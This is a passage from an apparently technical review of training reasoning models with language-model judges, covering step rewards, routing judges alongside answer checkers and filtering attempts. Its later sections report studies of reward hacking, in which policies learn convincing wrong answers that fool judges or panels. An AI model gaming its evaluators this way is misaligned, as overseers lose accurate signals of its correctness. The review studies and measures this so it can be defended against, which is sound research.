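| Points reached, one reward per chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding correct chunks as well as the final answer worked less well than rewarding the answer alone. This is consistent with the distinction between a step being sound and a step making progress. The comparison is imperfect, because the correctness judge was given each chunk on its own, while the progress judge was also given the text before it.

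The two versions of the point reward differ mainly in where they assign credit, which matters for pairwise judges too. At length 16, a single reward per attempt raised success from 8.4% to 33.4%, so a judge that ranked failures by progress could be valuable even if it didn't score individual steps. At length 24, the same reward was no better than the outcome reward, and only separate rewards for chunks helped. A pairwise judge that ranked every failure correctly might therefore still be of little use on very long problems.

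Even the chunk rewards depended on other parts of the procedure. All the methods based on points added the outcome reward to the progress reward. Without the outcome reward, success at length 24 reached only 6.3%, hardly more than before training. Fu and colleagues found that the outcome reward trains the policy to format its answer and finish within the token limit. Dividing by the standard deviation also removed most of the gain, reducing success from 19.1% to 7.1%.

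Ordinary resampling returns only zeros on problems that the policy cannot solve unaided, so Fu and colleagues adapted the test to check the judge on them. They put the beginning of the reference solution in the prompt, let the policy continue, and compared its success rate with the average number of points the judge counted at the end. Both should rise from near zero towards their maximum as more of the solution is supplied. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with the prompt they chose and 0.768 with a standard grading prompt. If there were no ties, the two measures would put about 93% of pairs in the same order with the chosen prompt, against 88% with the standard one. The 0.856 probably makes the judge look better than it is, because Fu and colleagues selected the prompt by this criterion and both measures naturally rise with the length of the hint.

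In their experiment closest to a cold start, Fu and colleagues used mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Under the outcome reward, training could use about 0.2% of the attempts, because the attempts in every other group all received the same reward. With point rewards, it could use about 95%. When they tested the policies with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, those trained on points did better than those trained with GRPO or with POPE, which shows the policy the beginning of a reference solution.

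A training limit of 4,000 tokens worked at least as well as one of 8,000. At 4,000, the policy never reached an answer, so it could earn rewards only for intermediate points. At 8,000, it learned to guess early and stop. This is encouraging evidence that a policy can learn from partial progress alone, at least when it later gets enough tokens to finish. But the policy failed partly because it ran out of tokens, which makes this an easier case than a problem it could not solve at any length.

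Results on a broader set of problems were mixed. Training on points raised a similar model's accuracy on the training problems from 15.6% to 25.8%, compared with 20.3% for the outcome reward. The model trained on points scored lower than the one trained on the outcome reward on AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%), but higher on HMMT, another competition (37.9% against 35.4%).

Since the method needs a reference solution, a developer could instead train the policy to imitate that solution. Fu and colleagues tried this, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 51.0% to 9.8%. The solutions were short write-ups without the long reasoning that normally precedes them, so imitation may have taught the policy to skip that reasoning. Full reasoning traces might have worked better. But for a developer who has only finished solutions, using them to judge attempts was clearly better here.

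### Partial credit that a program can check

SCOPE-RL, the method with hidden sub-answers described earlier, avoids a judge in its first stage. For m sub-questions, of which the first L are right without a gap, Liu and colleagues set the reward to

reward = 0.5 × L/m + 0.5 × (1 if all the sub-answers and the final answer are right, otherwise 0).

With four sub-questions, an attempt that answers the first two correctly and the third incorrectly gets 0.25, even if its later answers, including the final one, are correct. An attempt that answers all four correctly but gives a wrong final answer gets 0.5. All the tokens of an attempt share the credit, as with a pairwise judge.

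The training procedure uses this reward only on problems the policy usually gets wrong. It first samples eight attempts at the original problem. If fewer than half are right, it discards them and samples eight new ones with the sub-questions in the prompt. Average accuracy on the four tests fell from 65.9% to 58.5% when every problem came with sub-questions, and to 58.9% when fixed difficulty labels decided which ones did. Keeping the selection but dropping the sub-questions gave 56.9%, only about a point above GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained on a second collection of problems, Big-Math, the first stage again beat GRPO, 62.4% to 53.6%.

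Liu and colleagues also found, on 755 problems with four sub-questions each, that the untrained model answered the main question correctly more often when it had answered more sub-questions correctly before its first mistake. This could be partly because the model gets further on easier problems and is also more likely to solve them. They therefore tested the model on the same problems without the sub-questions, and its accuracy was lower. This shows that the sub-questions help, but a stricter test of whether the progress itself matters would be to resample the rest of the solution from a correct and an incorrect sub-answer to the same problem.

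With 128 attempts per problem, the model trained this way solved 14 of the 15 problems in each half of AIME 2025, and the GRPO model solved 13 in each. The two models solved the same number of problems on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method does not narrow the range of problems the model can solve and may even widen it. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second rests on one extra problem in each half of AIME 2025.

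A language-model judge is used only in the second stage, where it labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error. It labels only attempts with correct final answers, and every failed attempt gets 0 in this stage. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that the policy could not earn rewards for short or fluent wrong answers, and they let only a program give credit for failed attempts. In the second stage, average accuracy rose by only half a point, to 66.4%, while the average response became 16% shorter. When they mixed the two kinds of reward from the beginning, accuracy reached only 61.0%.

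### Is step-by-step feedback necessary?

A theoretical result seems to suggest that all this extra detail is unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared learning from a reward for every step with learning from only the total reward of each attempt. They considered a fixed collection of attempts. Their procedure looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, and then trains a policy on these estimates. They proved that the resulting error is at most proportional to

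H^(3/2) × √(C / number of attempts),

where H is the number of steps. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often that happens in the data. If the new policy takes a step half the time that appears in 1% of the data, C is at least 50.

If the procedure values one step 0.3 too high and the next 0.3 too low, the errors cancel in that attempt's total. They don't cancel in the totals of attempts that reach or leave the situation between those steps by a different route, and with good coverage, attempts overlap often enough to expose such errors. Learning from totals therefore needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows as a power of H, not exponentially. That factor can still be large. The bound on the number of attempts grows as H³, which is a million for 100 steps.

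The result extends to pairwise comparisons of whole attempts if the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model based on the true rewards. The error bound then also grows exponentially with the range of those rewards, because when one attempt is far better than another, the verdict is almost certain and no longer indicates the size of the gap. So comparisons of whole attempts can, in principle, be enough to identify the good steps.

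A cold start breaks the coverage condition. If the current policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always succeeds reaches correct endings a thousand times as often, so C is at least 1,000. If the data contain no correct endings, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The problem is worse for text because, as Jia and colleagues point out, when each token is a step, the situation is the entire text so far. Attempts therefore share no situations after they diverge, and good coverage requires the data to include whole successful attempts. Fu and colleagues restore some overlap by treating two texts as equivalent if they have reached the same points.

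The exponential gap in Fu and colleagues' analysis is therefore compatible with this theorem. If a task has ten steps and the policy gets each right half the time, a perfect policy completes the task without mistakes 1,024 times as often as the current one. C is then at least 1,024, which matches the rough number of attempts in Fu and colleagues' analysis. Their method also changes the reward. Jia and colleagues assume that the step rewards are never negative and add up to the total, so an attempt with a total of 0 has a reward of 0 at every step. Step-by-step feedback on that attempt would give no information beyond the outcome. A judge that gives credit to a failed attempt adds information from its own knowledge or from a reference solution, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this information is right.

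Jia and colleagues also examined which resampling estimates make good step rewards. They proved that rewarding each step by how much it changes any fixed policy's chance of success leads to the same best policy as the outcome reward. Rewarding the chance of success after the step can lead to a worse policy. This supports rewarding improvement, as Fu and colleagues do with their chunks, rather than a promising position. But the proof concerns the policy that would earn the most under the reward. It assumes that training can find that policy and that the estimates are accurate wherever the policy might go, so it does not rule out failures like those of the progress rewards in the graph search.

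## Combining the judge with an answer checker

A task that rewards correct final answers already has an answer checker, so a developer can use a judge alongside it. How the training procedure combines the two determines which groups the judge affects and whether its verdict can override the checker's.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement uses the judge alone. A weighted sum multiplies the judge's reward by a fixed weight and adds it to the checker's 1 or 0. Routing uses the checker when its rewards vary within a group of attempts and the judge when they don't. In the last arrangement, the judge only refines the checker's result, either by ranking the correct attempts to break ties or by filtering which attempts the policy trains on.

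| Arrangement | All-wrong group | Mixed group | All-correct group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | Judge's ranking | Judge's ranking, even against the checker | Judge's ranking |
| Weighted sum | Judge's ranking | Mostly the checker, if the weight is small | Judge's ranking |
| Routing | Judge's ranking | Checker only | Judge's ranking |
| Tie-breaker | No signal | Checker, with the judge ordering the correct attempts | Judge's ranking |
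| Filter | No signal | Checker, on the attempts the judge keeps | No signal |

Suppose four attempts at the quiz problem answer 27, 36, 20 and 41. Only 27 is right, but the judge ranks the attempt that answered 36 first because it is better written. The win rates are 0.67, 1, 0.33 and 0. With the judge alone, the advantages are +0.45, +1.34, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update reinforces 36 more than the correct answer. If the reward is the checker's result plus 0.2 times the win rate, the advantages are +1.71, −0.33, −0.62 and −0.76. Routing and the tie-breaker both give the right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

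The judge alone, the weighted sum and routing give identical advantages when all four attempts are wrong, whatever the weight. In the weighted sum, every reward is then 0.2 times a win rate, and GRPO cancels the 0.2 when it divides by the standard deviation. A small weight therefore limits the judge's influence in groups with both right and wrong attempts, but not in all-wrong groups. To limit it in all-wrong groups too, a developer has to skip the division or shrink the advantages afterwards.

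*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a weighted sum to train a model on mathematics problems, with attempts in groups of 16. It standardizes the judge's preference scores within each group, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to the rewards for correctness and format. Two standardized scores in a group of 16 can differ by at most 5.7, so the judge can change the gap between two rewards by at most 0.57, which is too little to put a wrong attempt above a right one. The judge's score can still lead training to make a wrong attempt more likely. If one attempt in 16 is right and the format rewards are equal, a wrong attempt gets a positive advantage when its preference score is more than 0.63 standard deviations above average.

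*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that simply blending a reward model's scores with the checker's verdicts tended to make training unstable. Its method instead rescales the reward model's scores to between −α and α for wrong attempts and between 1 − β and 1 + β for right ones. If both constants are 0.1, wrong attempts get rewards from −0.1 to 0.1 and right ones from 0.9 to 1.1. Wrong attempts can therefore get different rewards, so a group with no right attempts still provides a training signal. On questions whose answers are hard to check automatically, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 66.3 with this method, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

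Some of that gain may come from correct answers that the checker missed, rather than from partial credit for failed reasoning. In a sample of 750 responses to such questions, one standard checker recognised only 39% of the correct answers, and a better one recognised 68%. A group in which every response fails the checker may therefore still contain correct answers in an unexpected format, which a reward model can usefully rank above the others.

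### Routing in *Reasoning Arena*

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct test of routing with a pairwise judge. They trained Mistral's Ministral-3-8B-Instruct for 1,500 steps with eight attempts per problem, using the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. They compared the checker alone with pointwise and pairwise judging, each applied either to every group or only to groups with zero variance. They averaged results over six tests, four in competition mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one in programming.

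| Reward | AIME 2026 | Average score | Attempts generated per step | Judge calls per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 46.0 | 46.3 | 908 | 0 |
| Pointwise judge on every group | 48.3 | 47.3 | 712 | 8 |
| All-pairs tournament on every group | 56.9 | 51.6 | 465 | 28 |
| Checker, with routed pointwise judge | 54.4 | 51.3 | 660 | 3.8 |
| Checker, with routed all-pairs tournament | 54.6 | 53.5 | 459 | 12.5 |
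| Checker, with routed live tournament | 59.0 | 53.9 | 455 | 7.7 |

Both routing and pairwise comparison helped. Routing raised the pointwise judge's average by 4.0 points and the all-pairs tournament's by 1.9. Tournaments beat pointwise scores by 4.3 points when the judge scored every group and by 2.2 with routing. The two pointwise judges used different prompts, so some of these differences may come from the wording. Zhou and colleagues give no error ranges, and the 0.4-point difference between the two routed tournaments is too small to show that the live schedule is better.

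Running the tournament on every group worked well partly because the judge had the reference answer. Such a judge can usually recognise the right attempts in a mixed group, so its ranking already contains much of the checker's information. Routing would probably matter more if the judge had to work out the answer itself.

The routed tournaments also needed about half as many attempts per step as the checker alone. The checker-only run discarded groups with zero variance and sampled more until the batch was full, while the routed runs could use nearly everything they generated. Time per step fell by 41% with the all-pairs tournament and by 27% with the live one. The live version was slower despite making fewer judge calls, probably because its policy produced longer responses. These figures don't account for the hardware needed to run the judge, a far larger model than the policy.

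The baseline kept filling its batches, so a lack of informative attempts does not explain why it did worse. The live run did better even though it replaced part of that data with judged groups, which made up 43% of its groups on average. The judged groups must have taught the policy something useful, or training on a wider range of problems must have prevented a decline. Zhou and colleagues report that the checker-only run often levelled off or got worse after early training, so part of the final gap may reflect a weak baseline.

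The result did not depend on one particular judge. Training with two smaller Qwen models as judges, with 235 billion and 122 billion parameters, also produced policies well ahead of the baseline. The live tournament also raised the programming score from 46.7 to 52.2, although Zhou and colleagues had removed coding problems from the training data.

A training procedure can also choose which comparisons to send to a judge without using an answer checker. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that takes little compute for most pairs of responses and sends only the uncertain pairs to a stronger judge. This worked better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. But the selection depends on the reward model's own confidence, so its confident mistakes never reach the judge. An answer checker needs no confidence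 estimate to show whether it has separated the attempts, because eight identical results mean it has not.

### How far the results apply to a cold start

The policy in *Reasoning Arena* did not start from near-zero success overall. It had already learned to follow instructions, and more than half of its groups contained both right and wrong attempts. The run that used only the checker scored 58.5% on AIME 2024 at the end of training. Some problems were surely beyond the policy at first, but it could learn relevant skills from many others.

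Zhou and colleagues also did not measure the effects of all-wrong and all-correct groups separately. All-wrong groups outnumbered all-correct ones early in training, and all-correct ones became more common later. The gap between the routed runs and the baseline was widest late in training, when the judge had more correct attempts to compare. This doesn't prove that the gain came from all-correct groups, because better reasoning learned from early failures could also take time to show. Sending only all-wrong groups to the judge in one run and only all-correct groups in another would show how much each contributed.

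The judge plays a different role in the two kinds of group. One published all-correct example asks how many functions have the formula ln(x² + 1) and the range {0, 1, 2}, where the functions differ only in their domains. Both responses give the correct answer, 9. The judge prefers the one that states explicitly that the domain cannot contain any other points, since these would add values to the range. Preferring the more complete explanation is reasonable, but the example provides little evidence about whether a judge can help a policy find an answer it has never found. In all-correct groups, the update also makes some correct attempts less likely.

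Showing the judge the reference answer adds no work for the developer, since the checker needs that answer too. But it also let the judge reward numerical closeness in the quiz problem, the published example in which every attempt was wrong. A positive advantage for the preferred attempt would reinforce its false pattern along with its sensible idea of trying small cases.

*Reasoning Arena* is therefore strong evidence that a judge can make otherwise unused groups useful for training a fairly capable model, but much weaker evidence that it can raise a policy's success rate above zero when the policy starts with no successes.

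### The gradient leak

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, recommend the opposite treatment of failed attempts. They train a model to write small Python tools, each with a description of how to call it, and to solve problems with these tools. A program checks that the function named in the description exists in the code, because the tool cannot work without it.

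In an early version, the reward was the sum of a format score, the share of test questions answered correctly with the tool, and half of a judge's quality score. When the named function was missing, the first two parts were zero, but the judge's rules only halved its score. If the judge still gave a broken tool 0.4, the total reward was

0 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The tool then gets a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below 0.2. Tam and colleagues call this a gradient leak, because some of the training signal reinforces attempts that the checker rejected. They advise setting the judge's reward to zero whenever the checker gives zero, or using the judge only to break ties among attempts that pass.

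The algebra is right, but Tam and colleagues' training run is poor evidence that the leak caused harm. The share of tools that failed the first structural check rose from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. However, they report that training stopped processing these attempts before the judge scored them, so the attempts could not have received partial credit. Even a reward of 0.2 would usually have left such an attempt far below its group's mean, since the average reward was about 2.1 at step 5.

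Another of their explanations fits better. The judge favoured code split into several helper functions, which also tended to do well on the test questions. The policy increasingly adopted this style, until its descriptions named functions that the code did not contain. The judge can therefore encourage failures by rewarding a habit in successful attempts, and a gate on failed attempts would not prevent that. Tam and colleagues also told the judge to check for missing functions, which addresses the problem more directly.

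The judge is most likely to reinforce wrong attempts when nearly every attempt fails, because the group's mean reward is then low. In an all-wrong group, the mean is half the average judge score, so every attempt that the judge rates above average gets a positive advantage. This is also how a judge helps in a cold start. Setting its reward to zero for failed attempts stops it from reinforcing wrong answers, but also leaves all-wrong groups with no training signal.

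Other developers have accepted this drawback. *ReCode* (2025) rewards good reasoning about programming problems only when the code passes its tests, to avoid reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* describes a run that added separate rewards for desirable behaviour to the reward for a correct answer. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. Verma argues that adjusting the reward weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, and gives the behavioural rewards only when the answer is correct. Withholding these rewards from wrong answers makes sense once a policy succeeds regularly, but it cannot help the policy reach its first success.

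Routing limits the damage from the judge's mistakes because it ignores the judge in mixed groups, so a well-written wrong attempt cannot gain from the judge there. In an all-wrong group of eight, an attempt that wins all its matches gets an advantage of about +1.5 if the judge ranks the group without contradicting itself. If another attempt in the group had been right, the same wrong attempt would have got −0.4, and the right one +2.6. The checker can therefore correct habits that the judge has wrongly encouraged on problems that the policy sometimes solves.

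On problems that the policy never solves, the judge alone determines every update, with no correction from the checker. These updates typically make about half of the attempts more likely, even though all of them are wrong. Routing is therefore safest on problems that the policy can already solve some of the time, where the judge is least needed.

A developer could also set the judge's reward to zero for some failures and not others. A program can detect a missing function or an unreadable answer exactly, and the judge should not excuse such obvious defects. An attempt at a mathematics problem that fails only on its final answer may still contain reasoning worth keeping, so the judge could still reward it. This approach would follow much of Tam and colleagues' advice without giving up the cold-start signal. None of the studies above tested this combination.

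### Filtering attempts instead of scoring them

A filter avoids rewarding the judge's preferences directly. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) samples more attempts than it needs, uses a process reward model to decide which to keep, and trains on the checker's rewards alone. Its method, PROF, scores each attempt by the average score of its steps. It keeps the highest-scoring correct attempts and tries to keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The PROF-POS version chooses the incorrect attempts at random, while PROF-BOTH drops those whose steps look sound.

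In the quiz example, the nearly correct attempt that answered 36 would normally get a negative advantage in a mixed group, which makes its good steps less likely too. PROF-BOTH can drop the attempt, so the update doesn't directly discourage those steps. The policy learns nothing from the attempt either, but a judging error does less harm when it causes a failed attempt to be dropped than when it gives that attempt a high reward.

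The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The blended method added the process score to the checker's reward.

| Policy | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-POS beat GRPO on all three models, while blending made all three worse. The policies trained on the blended reward wrote longer and more repetitive solutions, which raised their average step scores. Filtering was less sensitive than blending to the quality of the process reward model. When Ye and colleagues replaced that model with a much smaller one, the 7B policy still reached 51.0% with PROF-POS, against 47.5% with blending. The filter that ranked right and wrong attempts together worked worst, because many wrong attempts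 contain several correct steps and so have high average scores.

The filter improved the reasoning itself only modestly. Another model, Claude, found flaws in 26% of the correct responses that the 7B model wrote before training. Removing the lowest-scoring half removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from removing half at random. After training, 6% of correct responses had flaws with PROF and 8% with GRPO.

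PROF cannot train a policy that starts with no successes, because removing attempts from an all-wrong group leaves it all wrong. The filter also has less effect when successes are rare. If it keeps eight of 16 attempts, the target is four correct attempts. When only three are correct, it keeps all three, flawed or not. PROF-POS chooses the other five at random, so the process scores don't affect that group. The method gained most on test problems that the original model never solved, but these gains must have come from training groups that contained successes.

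### Learning to judge before learning to solve

Learning to judge can also help as a separate training stage, without a combined reward. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains the policy as a judge, then trains it to solve problems with an ordinary outcome reward. In the judging stage, the policy reads a problem and one worked solution, writes an analysis, and ends with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. It gets a reward if its verdict matches the answer checker's. The judging is pointwise, and the solving stage doesn't use a judge.

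Duo and colleagues started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had supervised training on reasoning. They trained it for 145 steps on judging and then 105 on solving, and compared it with a model trained for 250 steps on solving. They also tested the judging stage alone and a version whose first stage mixed judging and solving equally.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects | Average tokens, mathematics |
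|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 74.5% | 22,600 |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 73.7% | 23,400 |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 77.8% | 22,400 |
| Mixed stage, then solving | 79.7% | 75.0% | 16,400 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 78.1% | 14,800 |

Training on judging alone improved mathematics accuracy almost as much as training on solving did, although the policy never received a reward for solving a problem. Adding the solving stage improved accuracy further and made the solutions much shorter. Judging first scored within 0.1 points of mixing the two tasks in mathematics, but 3.1 points higher in other subjects. Duo and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise mistakes helps the policy abandon bad approaches early. The policy used fewer words such as "but" and "wait" in the solving stage, which is consistent with this explanation but may also reflect a change of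 style.

This method is appealing for a cold start because a policy may be able to judge solutions to a problem before it can solve the problem. If the policy is unsure whether a solution is right, about half of its verdicts will be correct, so a group of eight verdicts will almost always contain both rewards of 1 and rewards of 0. The policy can then learn from problems it has never solved, as long as someone else supplies correct solutions.

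Duo and colleagues did not test this. They took solutions from the policy and another model, and selected problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. During reinforcement learning, they also removed groups that were all correct or all incorrect. Their policy started at 74%, so the experiment shows that judging practice can improve a strong reasoner, but it doesn't show whether a weak one can reach its first success this way. A developer with correct solutions could also use them for supervised training, so a fair test would compare judging practice with that.

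### Withdrawing the judge as the policy improves

If the judge is mainly meant to get a policy out of a cold start, a developer could stop using the judge once the checker provides enough signal. This would leave the policy less time to exploit the judge's mistakes. The published schedules instead reduce the judge's weight according to the training step.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, train a model on questions about images. A reward model scores the quality of the thinking from 0 to 1, whatever the final answer, and the reward for an attempt is

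outcome reward + γ × α × e^(−step/T) × thinking score,

where T is the total number of training steps and α is a fixed weight. The exponential factor falls from 1 at the start to 0.37 at the end, so the thinking score never disappears. The trust weight γ is 1 if the correct attempts in a group have at least as high an average thinking score as the wrong ones. Otherwise it is lower, because the thinking scores disagree with the checker. The trained model scored 71.3 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, compared with 69.9 for GRPO.

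Neither safeguard works in an all-wrong group. The formula for γ cannot detect a misleading score without correct attempts to compare with the wrong ones. The exponential factor has no effect either, because Fan and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, which cancels it. If the outcome rewards are all 0 and three attempts have thinking scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 at both the first and last steps. The schedule reduces the influence of the thinking score only in mixed groups, where the checker already provides a signal.

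Withdrawing the extra reward too early can also reduce accuracy. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), which trains models to answer questions using retrieved documents, compared several schedules for rewards on the quality of thinking. A linear decline did worst, with average accuracy 2.35 points lower, and the paper suggests the extra rewards faded too soon. Fixed weights were fairly stable but not the best. These results favour some decline, but the right speed probably depends on how quickly the policy learns, and a schedule based on the step number cannot account for that.

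Routing automatically changes how many groups the judge handles as the policy's success rate changes, but it doesn't withdraw the judge permanently. The judge handles fewer groups as a problem's success rate rises towards 50%, then handles more as all-correct groups become common. To withdraw it permanently from problems the policy has learned to solve, a developer would have to send it only the all-wrong groups. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the two studies of schedules tested this or made the judge's weight depend on the policy's success rate.

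## How a policy learns to please the judge instead of reasoning better

Training reinforces whatever the judge prefers, whether or not it relates to reasoning. If a judge slightly favours long answers, a confident tone or a tidy layout, every group of attempts that differ in that trait pushes the policy a little towards it.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose 5% of attempts state their conclusions very confidently, and each update raises the odds of that style by 3%. After 100 updates, half the attempts have the style, and after 200, 95% do. Real growth is usually slower at first, because a rare style appears in few groups.

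Even when all eight attempts sound confident, a pairwise judge can still prefer the most confident one, so training can keep pushing the policy to sound more confident. The reward curve doesn't show this change because the average win rate is always 0.5.

A cold start makes the problem worse, because a persuasive wrong attempt rarely has to beat a correct one. A cold start also makes the problem worse when the judge accepts or rejects single attempts. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy succeeds half the time, 90% of the accepted attempts are right. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only about one in 12 accepted attempts is right, and rewarding the other 11 trains the policy to write convincing wrong answers.

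Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, expresses this as a limit on how far the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right attempts that it rejects. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. A policy with 90% accuracy can therefore inflate its acceptance rate by at most 10 points, while one with 1% accuracy can inflate it by up to 99 points.

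Early habits also affect what the policy can learn later, because each update trains on the policy's own attempts. If a judge preferred quiz attempts that assert a formula to ones that work through small cases, the policy would work through small cases less often. It might then stop using the approach most likely to lead to its first correct answer.

### Wrong answers that look right

Zhou measured how much of this gap a policy can exploit on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each question and judged its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou kept accuracy low by switching off the model's thinking and requiring a short answer format. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate on test questions from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed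 at about 20%.

The policy had learned to make more convincing mistakes. An unchanged copy of the original model accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap did not grow and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward was responsible. The effect varied between models. With Gemma as both policy and judge, only three of five runs showed the inflation.

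Stronger judges and panels helped only a little. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge still accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only when all three agreed, accepted 55% in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When the panel was used as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

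When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. Zhou also trained a policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the attempt and accepted only matching answers. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

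This defence needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of these problems when allowed to think, but on programming tasks, committing to an answer first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse. The defence also offers little help in a cold start. When every attempt in a group is wrong, a judge that accepts only matching answers provides no more signal than an answer checker. A pairwise judge could solve the problem first and then compare the reasoning of two failed attempts, but Zhou did not test that.

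### How capable does the judge have to be?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether a mediocre judge is good enough when it is well ahead of a weak policy, or whether only the judge's own ability matters. He trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against frozen judges, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges saw no reference answer and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and the policy's reward came from the judge's relative confidence in "yes" and "no".

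The table shows the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps. The second column gives the judge's ranking accuracy before training, which is how often it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Answers accepted | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
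| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges limited the damage, but none clearly improved the policy's accuracy. Across all 12 combinations, the largest average gain at any point in training was 3.7 points. Rewarding correct answers with the same procedure raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges' rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9) even when rewarded for correct answers, so its lack of progress under the judges may have had other causes. But its accuracy was still 32% after 150 steps of training on correct rewards, so the collapses under weak judges were not inevitable.

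To separate the effect of the judge's lead over the policy from that of the judge's ability, Wang compared the 0.5B policy under the 3B Qwen judge with the 1.5B policy under the 7B Qwen judge. The first judge has the larger lead, so if the lead protected against hacking, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. Instead, it reached half of the possible increase in accepted wrong answers in about 26 steps, while the 1.5B policy took about 90. A second pair of combinations showed the same pattern.

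Judges with higher ranking accuracy also tended to be fooled less thoroughly in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14). Twelve combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. Still, the results don't support relying on a mediocre judge on the grounds that the policy is even weaker. Judge size alone is also a poor guide, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with between 37% and 85% of the possible increase, depending on the model family.

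Early stopping can limit the harm if the developer has an answer checker and some held-out problems. The 1.5B policy trained with a judge of the same size had the largest average gain, 3.7 points, at step 40. By step 150, it had fallen from 61% to 43%. Stopping at step 40 would have prevented the fall but preserved only a small gain.

Accuracy on the training attempts is less reliable for this purpose. Under the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller policy's training accuracy rose from 24% to 39%, while its average accuracy on held-out problems never exceeded the starting value. Wang measured held-out accuracy by always taking the policy's most probable next token, whereas the training attempts were random samples that had become more concentrated on answers the policy already favoured.

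In a cold start, even a held-out checker provides little information about whether the policy is improving. A policy with a 0.5% success rate solves one of 200 held-out problems on average, so the developer cannot tell whether that rate has doubled or halved. Testing the policy on easier problems, or letting it continue from partial solutions, would provide more information.

### When the policy also fools the grader

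Judges that reason before giving a verdict might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, such as creative writing, that have no answer checker. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, as a "gold-standard" judge whose verdicts they treated as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to agree with it, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. Finally, the gold-standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 new requests. A policy that exploits its training judge should score higher with that judge and lower with the gold standard.

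The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score from 0 to 9 directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the gold-standard judge (100 is perfect agreement) and how it rated the policies they trained.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
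|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold standard's written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
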